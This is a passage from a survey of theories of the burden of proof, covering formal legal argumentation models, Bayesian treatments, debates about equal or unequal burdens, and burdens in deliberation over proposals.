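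The father's reply defeats the neighbour's first argument, because an assumption fails as soon as there is evidence against it. The father's reply and the neighbour's answer contradict each other, so the court needs a reason to prefer one. Lawyers usually prefer the more specific rule, which here is the one about married people. The neighbour's answer therefore *strictly defeats* the father's reply, meaning that it defeats the reply without being defeated by it. If the court had no reason to prefer either, the two arguments would defeat each other. Because the father's reply is defeated, the neighbour's first argument stands again.

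An opponent can also attack the step from the premises to the conclusion. Evidence that a witness is a liar removes the reason for believing her story without showing that the story is false. Logicians call this kind of attack an *undercutter*.

When more arguments are involved, people need a procedure to work out which ones survive. Prakken and Sartor use a game in which a proponent puts forward an argument and an opponent brings every counterargument that defeats it. The proponent must strictly defeat each of those, the opponent attacks again, and so on. If the proponent can always leave the opponent without a reply, the argument is *justified*. An argument is *overruled* if a justified argument defeats it, and *defensible* if the conflict remains unresolved. The opponent only has to prevent a proof, so an unresolved conflict is enough for her but not for the proponent.

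### One killing, move by move

In this logic, a party has met the burden of persuasion for a claim if there is a justified argument for that claim when the proceedings end. The burden of production keeps its low legal threshold, and a judge decides, outside the logic, whether the evidence meets it. A party has the *tactical burden* when it would probably lose the issue if the proceedings stopped at that point.

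Prakken and Sartor apply these definitions to a murder trial. Killing with intent is murder, with an exception for self-defence.

| Move | Burden of production | Burden of persuasion | Tactical burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | Prosecution, for killing and intent | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| 1. The prosecution proves killing and intent | Defence, if it wants to plead self-defence | Prosecution | Defence |
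| 2. A defence witness says the victim threatened the accused with a knife | Nobody | Prosecution, which must now also disprove self-defence | Prosecution |
| 3. A prosecution witness says the accused had time to run away | Nobody | Prosecution | Defence |
| 4. The defence shows that this witness was a friend of the victim | Nobody | Prosecution | Prosecution |

The table assumes that each argument succeeds against the one before it. If the trial ended after move 4, the jury would acquit, because the prosecution's answer to the plea of self-defence would have failed.

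Only the tactical burden passes back and forth. The law settles in advance who has the burden of persuasion, and the jury decides once, at the end, whether it has been met. The defence met its burden of production for self-defence at move 2, and later doubts about its witness would not bring that burden back. The parties can reassess the tactical burden after every move. Prakken and Sartor therefore think that lawyers who describe the burden of production as shifting are confusing it with the tactical burden.

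The tactical burden is heavier for the prosecution. If its witness at move 3 had been no more convincing than the defence's, the two arguments would have defeated each other, self-defence would have been defensible, and the prosecution would have lost. At move 4, the defence only had to restore the doubt.

The judge might also have found the story about the knife too weak for a jury to consider, as happened with self-defence in Yasar Hussain's trial. Prakken and Sartor represent such a ruling as an argument that strictly defeats the plea and that nobody may answer.

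In 2001 Prakken changed the rules of the game to fit civil cases, so that one person can be the proponent on some claims and the opponent on others. Under the old rules, a defendant who pleaded insanity against a contract would have needed only a draw, as the opponent, although the law requires her to prove insanity. However, she has only a tactical burden if she relies on an exception to a commonsense generalisation and not to a legal rule. For example, if two witnesses say that she accepted the offer, she can attack their honesty without having to prove that they lied, because the plaintiff has to prove acceptance.

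### The tactical burden and Walton's evidential burden

Walton's evidential burden also passes back and forth, and it often but not always falls on the same person as the tactical burden. When Alma cited two more planners in support of her shop, Bernard had the evidential burden, but if Mira still wouldn't have invested, Alma had the tactical burden.

The evidential burden depends on whose argument has not yet been answered, while the tactical burden depends on what the judge would decide based on everything said so far. A party can only estimate that decision, because the judge doesn't compare the arguments until the end.

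A question alone also has no effect in Prakken and Sartor's game, where only an argument can defeat another argument. Bernard offered no argument when he asked what the planners were basing their opinion on, yet Alma plainly had to answer.

### Premises, assumptions and exceptions in Carneades

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, represent such questions as extra premises of the argument under attack. They named the model after an ancient Greek sceptic. Merely asking a critical question does not always move the burden, as Krabbe's dialogue about the skating weather showed. In Carneades, whether it does depends on the type of premise:

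- An *ordinary premise* always needs support.
- An *assumption* holds until somebody questions it, after which the arguer has to support it.
- An *exception* defeats the argument only if somebody establishes it.

In Alma's argument, the planner's prediction of a rise in value could be an ordinary premise, his having evidence for it an assumption, and his being biased an exception. Bernard could then ask about the evidence without giving a reason, but he would have to give one to ask about the bias.

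Gordon and colleagues had earlier called assumptions "presumptions". They dropped the word because questioning a legal presumption isn't enough to remove it.

Sorting the premises also allocates the burdens of proof, so people can disagree about the sorting, as Feteris found with claims and exceptions in law. For this sorting, Gordon and colleagues rely on argumentation schemes, which they say depend on the norms of a community. The schemes therefore give Bernard and Alma an answer only if they belong to a community that has settled the matter.

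### Standards of proof as tests on numbers

In Carneades an argument is *applicable* if its premises hold and none of its exceptions do. An audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight and sets the thresholds for the standards of proof. *Proof Burdens and Standards* (Gordon and Walton 2009) defines these standards as tests on the weights.

Suppose the claim is that a driver was using his phone when he hit a cyclist. The strongest applicable argument for it comes from the phone company's records and weighs 0.7. The strongest against it comes from a passenger who denies it and weighs 0.3. The audience has set a minimum weight of 0.5 for the supporting argument, a minimum lead of 0.3, and a maximum weight of 0.2 for the opposing argument.

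| Standard | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | The argument for the claim outweighs the one against | 0.7 is more than 0.3, so the claim passes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Also, the argument for the claim exceeds 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3 | 0.7 exceeds 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, so the claim passes |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Also, the argument against weighs less than 0.2 | It weighs 0.3, so the claim fails |

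Better phone records would not help the prosecution, because even if its argument weighed 0.95, the passenger's denial would still weigh 0.3. The prosecution has to attack the denial, perhaps by showing that the passenger was asleep. If that makes the denial inapplicable and there is nothing else against the claim, the claim passes all three tests. This seems right, because a reasonable doubt can survive a lot of evidence that doesn't address it.

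Only the strongest argument on each side counts, so five passengers whose denials each weigh 0.3 have no more effect than one. Rescher's method has the same limitation. Prakken has proposed an argument scheme that combines several testimonies into one stronger argument, which would avoid the problem.

The weights are not probabilities, so although they add up to one here, an audience could give the two arguments 0.9 and 0.8. Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proof Standards and Burdens* uses four standards of proof to help define five kinds of burden.

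### Whose standard it is

Carneades attaches a standard of proof to a statement whether or not anybody has to prove it. In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (2011), Prakken and Sartor objected that in law, one first decides whether a claim or its opposite must be proved, and applies a standard only to the one that must be. In Carneades, if the evidence for self-defence meets its standard, the accused has met a burden of persuasion for it. But in law the accused never had that burden, because the prosecution has to prove that there was no self-defence.

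The objection matters when there is doubt. At the start of a murder trial, a Carneades user has to treat self-defence as an exception, so that the defence must bring some evidence of it. If it stays an exception and the evidence is inconclusive, self-defence does not meet its standard, the exception fails, and the model yields a conviction even though the accused may well have acted in self-defence. To avoid this, the user has to rewrite the argument partway through the trial and make the *absence* of self-defence an ordinary premise. But if the prosecution then discredits the only evidence of self-defence without offering separate evidence that the accused did not act in self-defence, the rewritten premise has no support and the model yields an acquittal.

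In their own proposal, Prakken and Sartor distinguish a *default* burden of persuasion from an *inverted* one. A plaintiff normally has a default burden for his main claim, and if he doesn't meet it, the claim is merely unproved. An inverted burden falls on the other side for a particular point, and if that side doesn't meet it, the court accepts the opposite of what that side had to prove. In Italy, for example, a doctor sued for malpractice has to prove that she wasn't negligent. If the arguments for and against negligence weigh 0.5 each, the court treats her as negligent.

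Prakken and Sartor also build the standard of proof into the definition of defeat. In their criminal example, an argument must outweigh its rival by more than 0.8 to strictly defeat it. If the prosecution's argument against self-defence weighs 0.95 and the accused's weighs 0.05, the prosecution succeeds. At 0.7 against 0.3, the arguments defeat each other, so the prosecution fails even though its argument is more than twice as heavy. They say the numbers are only shorthand for judgements such as "much stronger".

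### Deciding when the arguments are level

In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, Calegari and Sartor (2020) first label each argument accepted, rejected or undecided, without considering who has to prove what. They then use the burdens of persuasion to settle the undecided ones.

In one of their examples, a woman intentionally shot and killed a robber in her house. She says he was threatening her with a gun, the prosecution says he was running away, and the evidence conflicts. After the first stage, the killing and the intent are accepted, but the threat, self-defence and murder are undecided. In the second stage, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion for the claim that she did not act in self-defence. The prosecution's argument for that claim is doubtful, so the model rejects it and accepts self-defence, and she is acquitted.

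They treat malpractice in the same way. The patient's injury is certain, but it is unclear whether the doctor followed the guidelines. The doctor has to show that she was not negligent and can't, so she is liable. In both examples the evidence does not settle one point, so the allocation of the burden of proof decides the case.

For Calegari and Sartor, a party with the burden needs an argument with no unresolved doubt at any step. If doubt remains about whether the prosecution's witness is reliable, her testimony that the robber was running away can't meet the burden.

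They also consider whether accepting a conclusion means accepting the facts it would normally rest on. In one version of the model, the doctor counts as negligent, but whether she followed the guidelines remains undecided. In another, she also counts as having broken them. The first version fits Ullmann-Margalit's account of presumption better, because a court can act on a conclusion without being entitled to believe it. Under the second, a court that acquits the woman also has to accept that the robber threatened her, although nobody has established that he did. The second version also can't be applied to some arguments that contradict their own starting point.

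Later work generalises the approach. *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation*, by Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor, allows a burden on any selection of arguments and considers only which arguments attack which, not their content. Their journal version, *A comprehensive account of the burden of persuasion in abstract argumentation* (2023), allows any number of levels of burden. *Burden of Persuasion*, by Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, uses meta-argumentation, in which some arguments are about other arguments.

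### Doubts that spread and critics who contradict themselves

A logic also needs a way to treat an argument that depends on a disputed fact. Suppose there is good evidence that Ralph signed a receipt at his office on Monday. If the office was closed that day, he didn't sign it there, but the evidence for and against the closure is evenly balanced. An *ambiguity-blocking* logic disregards the closure because it hasn't been established, and concludes that Ralph signed. An *ambiguity-propagating* logic doesn't draw that conclusion, because the office may have been closed. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) matches blocking to the civil standard and propagating to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and argues that a logic needs a separate method of proof for each. Propagating, the more cautious method, is appropriate where the penalty for being wrong outweighs the benefit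 of being right.

This exposes a weakness in Carneades. If the closure doesn't meet its own standard of proof, the argument that relies on it is inapplicable, so it is left out of the test for reasonable doubt. A user who wants the doubt to count has to remember to set a lower standard for the closure.

Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, examine how much a critic has to commit to. In their example, Miss Scarlett denies being at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard and Mr. Green both give evidence against her, but they place her at different exits of the library at the same time, so they can't both be right. Mrs. White can discredit Mustard and Professor Plum can discredit Green, but White and Plum contradict each other too. By the usual test, Scarlett needs one consistent story that answers both accusers, and she has none. Andrews and colleagues call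 this "Master versus Ignoramus", since only she has to be consistent.

They propose instead that a critic must choose a consistent line of attack and that Scarlett may tailor her answer to it, which lets her maintain her denial. In a stricter version, critics must also defend whatever they have put forward, and can't switch to another accusation when somebody answers the first.

Whether critics should have to be consistent depends partly on who has the burden of persuasion. In Hussain's appeal, the judges accepted that evidence of self-defence need not fit the accused's own story. An accused person only has to leave a doubt, so the prosecution may have to answer doubts that don't fit together. The prosecution has less claim to argue inconsistently. It is therefore useful to distinguish critics who must be consistent from those who need not be, but Andrews and colleagues don't set out to represent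 standards of proof, and a court could not tell from their definitions alone which version to use.

Other researchers doubt that evidence needs a special logic. The legal scholars Allen and Pardo hold that jurors compare the parties' explanations instead of calculating probabilities. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) replies that the same comparison can be made with probabilities, for instance by using posterior odds, which measure how much more probable one account is than another given the evidence. Prakken and Sartor had already allowed that, for questions of evidence, the argument game could be replaced by a probability that is compared with a standard of proof. They thought it less clear how a purely probabilistic model could represent a presumption based on fairness, such as one against the party with better access to the records.

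### Where the allocation comes from

The models show that the burdens are distinct and that one set of definitions can cover them all without contradiction. After move 1 in the murder trial, for example, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion while the defence has the tactical burden. People who argue about "the" burden of proof in such a case may be talking about different burdens.

But in all these models, somebody has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If Calegari and Sartor gave the woman who shot the robber the burden of proving self-defence, the same evidence would convict her, and nothing in their logic would count against the change. The reason not to make it is Trajan's comparison of the two mistakes, which comes from outside the model.

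Recent work on computer reasoning treats the allocation in the same way. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a method for making AI agents' reasoning auditable and leaves the burden of proof to external adjudication. *PYTHEN* (2026), a programming framework for legal reasoning, lets users write conditions and exceptions separately, so the law they encode determines which is which. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) says that an AI system should recognise when a fact is unproven and then apply the relevant rule on burdens, which differs between jurisdictions and sometimes favours weaker parties such as consumers. A system that simply picked the more likely story would ignore that rule.

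Prakken and Sartor have also modelled disputes about who has the burden of persuasion, which courts can settle by applying legal rules. Hanna and Eva, the sisters who disagree about whose weekend it is with the car, have no such rules, so in this model their claims would remain defensible. Even the tactical burden is uncertain, because neither sister can tell who would lose if they stopped arguing now. Prakken and Sartor end their 2009 paper by hoping that they have put a tactical burden of proof on anyone who disagrees with them. By their own definition, that depends on how someone would decide the matter if the debate stopped there, but no one has the role of deciding this debate.

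## The case against default burdens outside institutions

In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford argue that burdens of proof matter much less than theorists suppose when nobody has to decide the debate. A court needs a standard of proof because it has to reach a decision, whereas people arguing over dinner often just want to know how far to believe something. They may end up slightly more or less convinced without having to reach any particular level of confidence.

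Hahn and Oaksford call the borrowing of burdens of proof from law a "hasty transference" and trace it to Whately. They cite Kauffeld in support, but he objected only to the legal model, not to burdens of proof in ordinary life.

### How far to believe something

Hahn and Oaksford favour a Bayesian view, in which a belief is a probability between 0 and 1 that people revise as evidence comes in. Suppose Ada finds an unsigned landscape in a charity shop and wonders whether Tom Harker, a local artist, painted it. About one in ten such pictures is his, so her starting probability, or *prior*, is 0.1. Then she finds a framer's label on the back. The same label is on 80 per cent of Harker's pictures and 20 per cent of the others, so it is four times as likely to be there if the picture is his.

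Out of 100 such pictures, Harker painted 10, and 8 of those have the label. Of the other 90, 18 have it. So Harker painted 8 of the 26 labelled pictures, and Ada's new probability, or *posterior*, is 8/26, about 0.31. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 0.64. The calculation is the same whether Ada or the shopkeeper argues first, and neither view wins by default.

If Ada had turned the picture over and found no label, the probability would have fallen to about 0.03, because only 2 of the 74 unlabelled pictures are Harker's. Doubting the claim because the label is missing would be an argument from ignorance. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) hold that some such arguments are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The missing label would be strong evidence against the claim because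 most of Harker's pictures have one. The fact that nobody has disproved ghosts is only weak evidence that they exist, because nobody would have disproved them whether they existed or not. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford apply the same approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, and think these arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content.

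Walton used the burden of proof to explain why some arguments from ignorance are good and others bad, as in his case of the dry cleaner and the missing dress. The Bayesian explanation doesn't need a burden, but it covers only some of the cases. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes knowing that there are no footprints in the snow from not knowing whether there are any. He also separates arguments from ignorance that conclude something is true from those that conclude a court should treat it as true. The lack of any record in the cleaner's books is some evidence that the customer never brought in the dress. If the books had burned, the judge would have had no such evidence but would still have ruled against her, and only the burden of proof explains that. Hahn and Oaksford can accept this, since a judge has to decide.

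Ada's prior of 0.1 is an estimate, not a presumption against Harker, and she needs grounds for it. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, distinguishes the two in criminal trials. He would have jurors ignore what they know about conviction rates and acknowledge that they have seen no proof yet. Priors also differ between people. A customer who knows that Harker lived next door to the shop might start at 0.5, and the label would raise his estimate to 0.8. He and Ada could ask each other about their starting figures, but neither would have to answer first.

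### What to do about it

Suppose the picture is worth £100 if Harker painted it and nothing otherwise, and the shop wants £10. If Ada buys it and Harker didn't paint it, she loses £10. If she leaves it and he did, she misses a profit of £90. According to decision theory, she should buy it if her probability that Harker painted it is higher than the cost of wrongly buying divided by the sum of the costs of both errors. That threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 0.1. Her probability is 0.31, so she should buy the picture.

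If the shop wants £90, the costs are reversed. The threshold becomes 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and she should not buy the picture.

The formula comes from comparing the expected cost of each option, which is the probability that the option is a mistake multiplied by what the mistake would cost. At the lower price, buying the picture has an expected cost of about £7 (0.69 × £10), and not buying it has an expected cost of about £28 (0.31 × £90). At the higher price, the expected costs are about £62 and £3, respectively. The threshold is the probability at which the two options have the same expected cost.

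Only the price has changed, so the standard of proof depends on the decision rather than the claim about Harker. Hahn and Oaksford connect the burden of proof with "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted". Ullmann-Margalit asks which mistake would be worse, and the threshold depends on how much worse it would be. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The court won't necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, because that ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well jurors can tell.

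### Walton and Macagno's reply

Walton and Macagno replied in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* that legal and everyday arguments have the same underlying structure. They rely on Wigmore, who thought that anyone trying to persuade someone else risks failing, "whether in the market, home, or the forum". In his view, the law differs mainly in specifying which points each side has to prove.

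They accept that the distinction between the burden of production and the tactical burden may not matter in conversation, where no judge can keep an issue from a jury. But they keep the global burden, which consists of the participants, the claim one of them has to prove or cast doubt on, and the standard of proof.

Walton and Macagno's main example, Wigmore's investor, doesn't count against Hahn and Oaksford, because she has a decision to make and therefore a threshold for how convinced she must be. A counterexample would have to be a case in which nobody has to decide anything.

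They also answer the objection that people often start arguing without agreeing on an issue or a standard of proof. They say that we can't call a remark irrelevant without knowing what it should be relevant to, and that the same goes for judging an argument from ignorance. An analyst can work out the issue from the context and the speakers' roles. They are right about relevance, but there can be an issue without anyone having a burden of proof. Ada and the shopkeeper can both see that the weight of the frame has nothing to do with who painted the picture, although neither has to prove anything. Hahn and Oaksford offer a separate explanation of arguments from ignorance.

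Even the legal model is controversial. Richard Gaskins argued in 1992 that advocates use the burden of proof to make arguments from ignorance against each other, and that public debate increasingly does the same. Ronald Allen, an American scholar of evidence law, replied that courts announce their standards of proof in advance, so both sides know what they have to do. This is a good defence of trials, but it doesn't extend to conversations, where nobody announces a standard beforehand.

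### Lewiński's three classes

Allen is more sceptical about other parts of the law of proof. In 1981 he argued that "presumption" is only a label for various decisions about how to run a trial, and that courts should stop using it. In *Larry Laudan, the pursuit of truth, and the meaninglessness of burdens* (2026), he extended his scepticism to burdens of persuasion. Lewiński (2017) makes a similar case against presumptions in argumentation theory, sorting them into three classes and explaining each using other concepts. He doesn't reject burdens of proof, and suggests, half in jest, that anyone who wants to keep the concept of presumption bears one.

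| Class | Example | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework presumptions, which make conversation possible | People mean what they say | The principle of charity and Grice's maxims |
| Formal presumptions, which are rules for drawing conclusions | Someone missing for seven years is dead | Ordinary non-deductive inference, or a rule that an institution has declared |
| Material presumptions, which are premises that people accept without conclusive proof | What a reliable witness saw | Aristotle's *endoxa* (reputable opinions) and the common ground between speakers |

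For framework presumptions, Lewiński draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined an interpreter faced with a completely unknown language. She can't work out what its speakers mean unless she assumes that most of what they say is true. Treating people as truthful is therefore a condition of understanding them. Lewiński points out that material presumptions are usually conclusions of earlier arguments, which people could repeat if challenged.

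For legal presumptions, he uses Searle's idea of a constitutive rule, which has the form "X counts as Y in context C". If two people die in the same disaster and nobody can tell who died first, English law treats the younger as having survived the elder, while Polish law treats them as having died together. The laws differ because each country declared its own rule, not because either has better evidence about disasters.

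Lewiński's argument is convincing for framework and material presumptions, but less so for rebuttable legal ones. In chess, a king in check with no legal move counts as checkmated, and no further evidence could show otherwise. But if Alun Pryce, the husband missing for eight years, walked into the courtroom, he would no longer count as dead. Even if Lewiński drops the word "presumption", his rule would have to be that Pryce counts as dead *until there is sufficient reason to think he is alive*, which is what Ullmann-Margalit meant by a presumption.

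### Equal burdens when truth is the aim

Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that people who only want the truth should normally share the burden of proof equally. They think textbooks have generalised from unusual cases, such as debates and trials. One debating society forbids judges to penalise a team's factual error unless the other team points it out, which would be absurd if the judge were trying to find the truth. A New Zealand court, concerned with the defendant's rights as well as the facts, dismissed a charge of possessing marijuana because the police had found the drug in his pocket during an unlawful search.

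Safety also justifies unequal burdens. If a handyman's ladder is too short to reach Tim's gutters and Tim offers his own, Tim has to show that his ladder is safe. Dare and Kingsbury argue that Tim has this burden because of the harm a mistake could cause, not because he made the claim. In their view, leaving a hundred gutters dirty is better than having one person fall.

Their example of a misplaced burden of proof is the reception of research on stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link between ulcers and a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. That year an Australian medical society rejected only 8 of the 67 papers submitted for its meeting, including Marshall's, although he had found the bacterium in every patient with a duodenal ulcer. He and Warren ran a controlled trial of antibiotics in 1988,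 and the US National Institutes of Health endorsed the treatment in 1994.

Dare and Kingsbury agree that newcomers usually have more work to do. They think both sides have the same burden of proof, but defenders of an established theory have already met it because they can point to evidence that others have gathered.

They also give the doctors a possible defence. Acid-reducing drugs were safe and healed about 95 per cent of patients, while the proposed antibiotics had side effects, so the doctors may have been reasonable to ask for stronger proof before changing treatment. This is a threshold for prescribing, like Ada's for buying. It doesn't apply to the society, which only had to decide whether to let Marshall speak.

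Dare and Kingsbury accept unequal burdens of proof in an inquiry aimed at truth if the inequality helps people find it. A used-car buyer has to check the car because the seller knows more but has a reason to hide its faults. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they have the records. The burden is on the less informed person in the first case and the better informed person in the second, so this test gives little guidance until someone has worked out the incentives.

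### Having evidence and giving it

*Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2013) defends unequal burdens by distinguishing an *attitudinal* burden, to have enough evidence for a view, from a *dialectical* burden, to present evidence in a discussion. The paper compares the evidence to a visa, which a visitor must have throughout her stay but must show only when an official asks.

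They agree with Dare and Kingsbury about attitudinal burdens. Evidence that raises the probability of a claim by 0.2 lowers the probability of its opposite by 0.2, so someone who only wants the truth has no reason to set a higher standard for one than for the other. The standards differ only when one mistake would be worse than the other, as with the ladder. If a driver who is running late reaches a fork and would lose as much by wrongly turning left as by wrongly turning right, the standard is the same for both turns.

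Dialectical burdens can be unequal even when truth is the only aim, because people have limited time to look for it. Aijaz and colleagues describe three situations in which this often happens:

- Someone says something plausible, such as that his name is Chris. Anyone who doubts it should give a reason.
- Someone makes an outrageous claim, such as that the Crimean War was faked. He has to defend it, because nobody could conclusively refute someone who says all the records are forgeries.
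- Someone has evidence that the others would struggle to find, as a taxpayer does. It is quicker for her to share it.

They treat these as rules of thumb that depend on the purpose of the discussion. The pianist Edward Steuermann once met a man who had written an essay showing that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said he did, and the man called him a liar. Onlookers could reasonably take Steuermann's word. But to convince the man himself, he would have to offer some evidence, perhaps by playing a piece.

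### What would decide between them

The two sides agree on how much evidence a belief needs, so they can disagree only about who should have to give reasons. Both would judge a rule about this by whether it helps people find the truth, so the question is partly empirical. Answering it would require comparing groups that make challengers argue first with groups that expect reasons from everyone, and counting both the false claims each group avoids discussing and the true ones it delays. Neither paper does this. Dare and Kingsbury mention experiments in which people thought that whoever starts an argument has the burden of proof, but these show only what people believe about the burden.

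The ulcer case supports the distinction between the two burdens. It was reasonable to expect Marshall and Warren to argue first, since they were contradicting a theory with evidence behind it. They did, and the mistake was to hold their evidence to a higher standard than the evidence that acid caused ulcers. An unequal dialectical burden is therefore easier to defend if it ends once the challenger has given reasons.

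Hahn and Oaksford could accept a burden of this limited kind, because choosing which claims to examine is itself a decision. If wasting an afternoon on a false claim is a loss of 1 and ignoring a true one is a loss of 9, a claim is worth examining once its probability is above 0.1. The claim about the Crimean War falls far short of that threshold, but Marshall's findings probably met it.

These considerations help less in philosophy, where people may dispute even how plausible a claim is. William Lycan holds that anyone who says something is impossible must argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious. On this view, people who think free will is compatible with determinism can wait for their opponents to argue. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, finds that no such rule helps, whether it assigns the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe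 it or by the consequences of a mistake. He thinks this makes it hard to see how philosophers could resolve many of their most important questions. Dare and Kingsbury's equal burdens wouldn't resolve them either, but they would let both sides stop claiming to win by default.

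## Whether claims and proposals need different burdens

People can hold a claim with more or less confidence, but they either adopt a proposal or don't. Ada could be 31 per cent sure that Harker painted the landscape, but she still had to either buy it or not. Rescher developed his account of the burden of proof for claims, and debate coaches developed theirs for proposals. Theorists disagree about whether one account can cover both.

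### Kock's objection to passing the burden back and forth

Kock (2007), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, criticises Walton's account of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. In practical reasoning, people argue for an action, and an action can't be true or false. When a president proposes to invade Iraq, his claim that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction may be false, but the invasion is neither true nor false.

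In Walton's scheme, someone names a goal and an action that would serve it, and this creates a presumption in favour of the action. The other side can then ask critical questions:

- Are there other ways to reach the goal?
- Is the action possible?
- Are there other goals to consider?
- Would the action have other consequences that matter?

An unwelcome answer returns the burden to the person who wants the action. Kock compares this to a toggle switch that turns the presumption on and off.

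He objects that nearly every proposal gets an unwelcome answer. Almost any public policy costs money that could serve some other goal, and its supporters can't deny this. If that were enough to defeat the presumption, no proposal would survive. Conversely, a critic who can't refute an argument for a proposal has to accept the proposal for the time being, even if he has better arguments against it.

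Kock's main example is the debate over adopting the euro, which Danish voters rejected in 2000 and Swedish voters in 2003. One argument for the euro was that travellers would have to change money less often. The argument is true, relevant and impossible to rebut, but hardly anyone would adopt a currency for that reason alone. It is also reasonable for the argument to matter more to a businesswoman who is often abroad than to a man in an inland village who seldom travels.

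Kock argues that voters would disagree even if they thought of the country and not of their own convenience. For some Britons, the pound's value as a national symbol was enough to decide the matter. Others cared about the symbol but cared more about the economic arguments, and a few disliked that kind of national feeling so much that they would have been glad to see the pound go.

So there were good reasons on both sides, and voters had to weigh them. Kock thinks this weighing is partly subjective and sees nothing wrong with that. He denies that it makes him a relativist, because only the strength of reasons based on values varies from person to person, not facts such as whether the euro makes travel easier. He also asks whether argumentation theorists really intend to tell voters how much weight to give national identity.

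Kock is right about the critical questions, since pointing out that a policy has drawbacks doesn't refute the argument for it. His objection is weaker against burdens of proof in general. The Carneades model already lets an audience weigh arguments on both sides, so a formal model can allow for degrees of strength and personal judgement. Kock also grants that there might have been a presumption for the euro if only convenience had mattered, which is close to what Walton meant by a presumption.

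Kock adds that the model does social harm by encouraging politicians to refuse to admit that their opponents have any good arguments, as if one admission would commit them to the whole proposal. Many politicians do behave like this, but he gives no evidence that ideas about presumption are the cause. Politicians may refuse because they expect voters to punish concessions.

### Walton on when a burden arises

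By 2006 Walton had accepted that people deliberate about proposals, as Kock acknowledges. His *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* (2010) considers when anyone in a deliberation has a burden of proof. At the opening stage the group has only a question, such as how to provide all Americans with health insurance. People then suggest ideas and argue for and against them, without committing themselves to any.

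Walton hypothesizes that a burden arises only at the argumentation stage, when people begin to defend particular solutions. The deliberation has then shifted into a persuasion dialogue. He calls the shift an *embedding*, because the persuasion still serves the group's goal of deciding what to do. In *Burdens of Proof in Different Types of Dialogue* (2014), a revised version of the paper, he calls this part of the discussion the "persuasion interval".

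Walton applies the idea to a debate in the Rhode Island legislature over no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident. Both sides presumably wanted lower premiums. Supporters said no-fault insurance would reduce them, while opponents said it wouldn't and that good drivers would end up paying for bad ones. On his hypothesis, each side took on a burden of proof when it began to defend its own policy, including the side that wanted to keep the existing system.

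Wigmore gives another example, in which a man finds a purse on a crowded pavement and a stranger claims it. The finder demands proof, gets an unconvincing answer and keeps the purse. When the stranger describes the contents exactly, the finder hands it over. In Wigmore's view, doubt leads to inaction, so the person who wants something done has to remove the doubt.

It isn't always obvious what counts as inaction, though. Walton also discusses imported heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Contaminated supplies had killed patients in the United States, where officials could stop a shipment at the border only by showing that it was unsafe. A member of a congressional committee suggested that importers should have to show that it was safe. An official in doubt would let the shipment through under the old rule and hold it back under the proposed one, and he could describe either as leaving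 things as they are.

The committee member's suggestion resembles the *precautionary principle*. On Walton's rough definition, if an action might cause severe or irreversible harm, and there is no conclusive scientific evidence that it won't, the burden of proof falls on those who advocate it. Regulators used the principle to stop ships from emptying their bilges into the sea when there was too little data to assess the risk.

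Critics say the precautionary principle could impose an impossible burden on anyone who wants to sell a new food, and that caution can do harm too. They cite a cholera outbreak that followed from fear of chlorinated water. They also cite reluctance to fortify food with folic acid, which reduces birth defects, for fear that it would mask a vitamin deficiency.

The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder than Walton's definition. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

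As Walton defines it, the precautionary principle determines who has the burden before anyone has argued for anything. This is compatible with his hypothesis if people adopt the principle in advance, as a rule for whoever later defends a risky plan.

### What a proposer has to show

Walton later took the stronger position, in 2019, that "there is no burden of proof in deliberation dialogue". Godden and Wells (2022) quote this in *Burdens of Proposing* and disagree. They accept that nobody has a burden at the opening stage. But they distinguish *proposing* an option for consideration from *recommending* it for adoption, and they argue that both carry a burden.

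Suppose a town is short of water and someone suggests towing an iceberg up the river. Nobody has to treat this as a recommendation, but the others may reasonably ask how it could work. In 2016 Walton and two colleagues held that people need not withdraw even a proposal they can't defend, but Godden and Wells think a proposer must be able to show, if asked, that the option is possible. They name four kinds of possibility, which roughly cover whether the world allows the option (worldly), whether the group is permitted to do it (deontic), whether it would serve the purpose (instrumental) and whether the group could carry it out (practical).

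In their notation, someone who proposes an action Φ has to show that we can do it (◇Φ), while someone who recommends it has to show that we should do it (□Φ). A speaker can reduce the burden by first admitting that the idea is far-fetched.

This explains why people may suggest options they wouldn't vote for. But it also turns the burden for a proposal into a burden for a claim, about either what is possible or what ought to happen. Kock would object only to the second kind of claim, because he denies that arguing for an action means arguing for a proposition about what one ought to do.

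### What people owe when they reject a presumption

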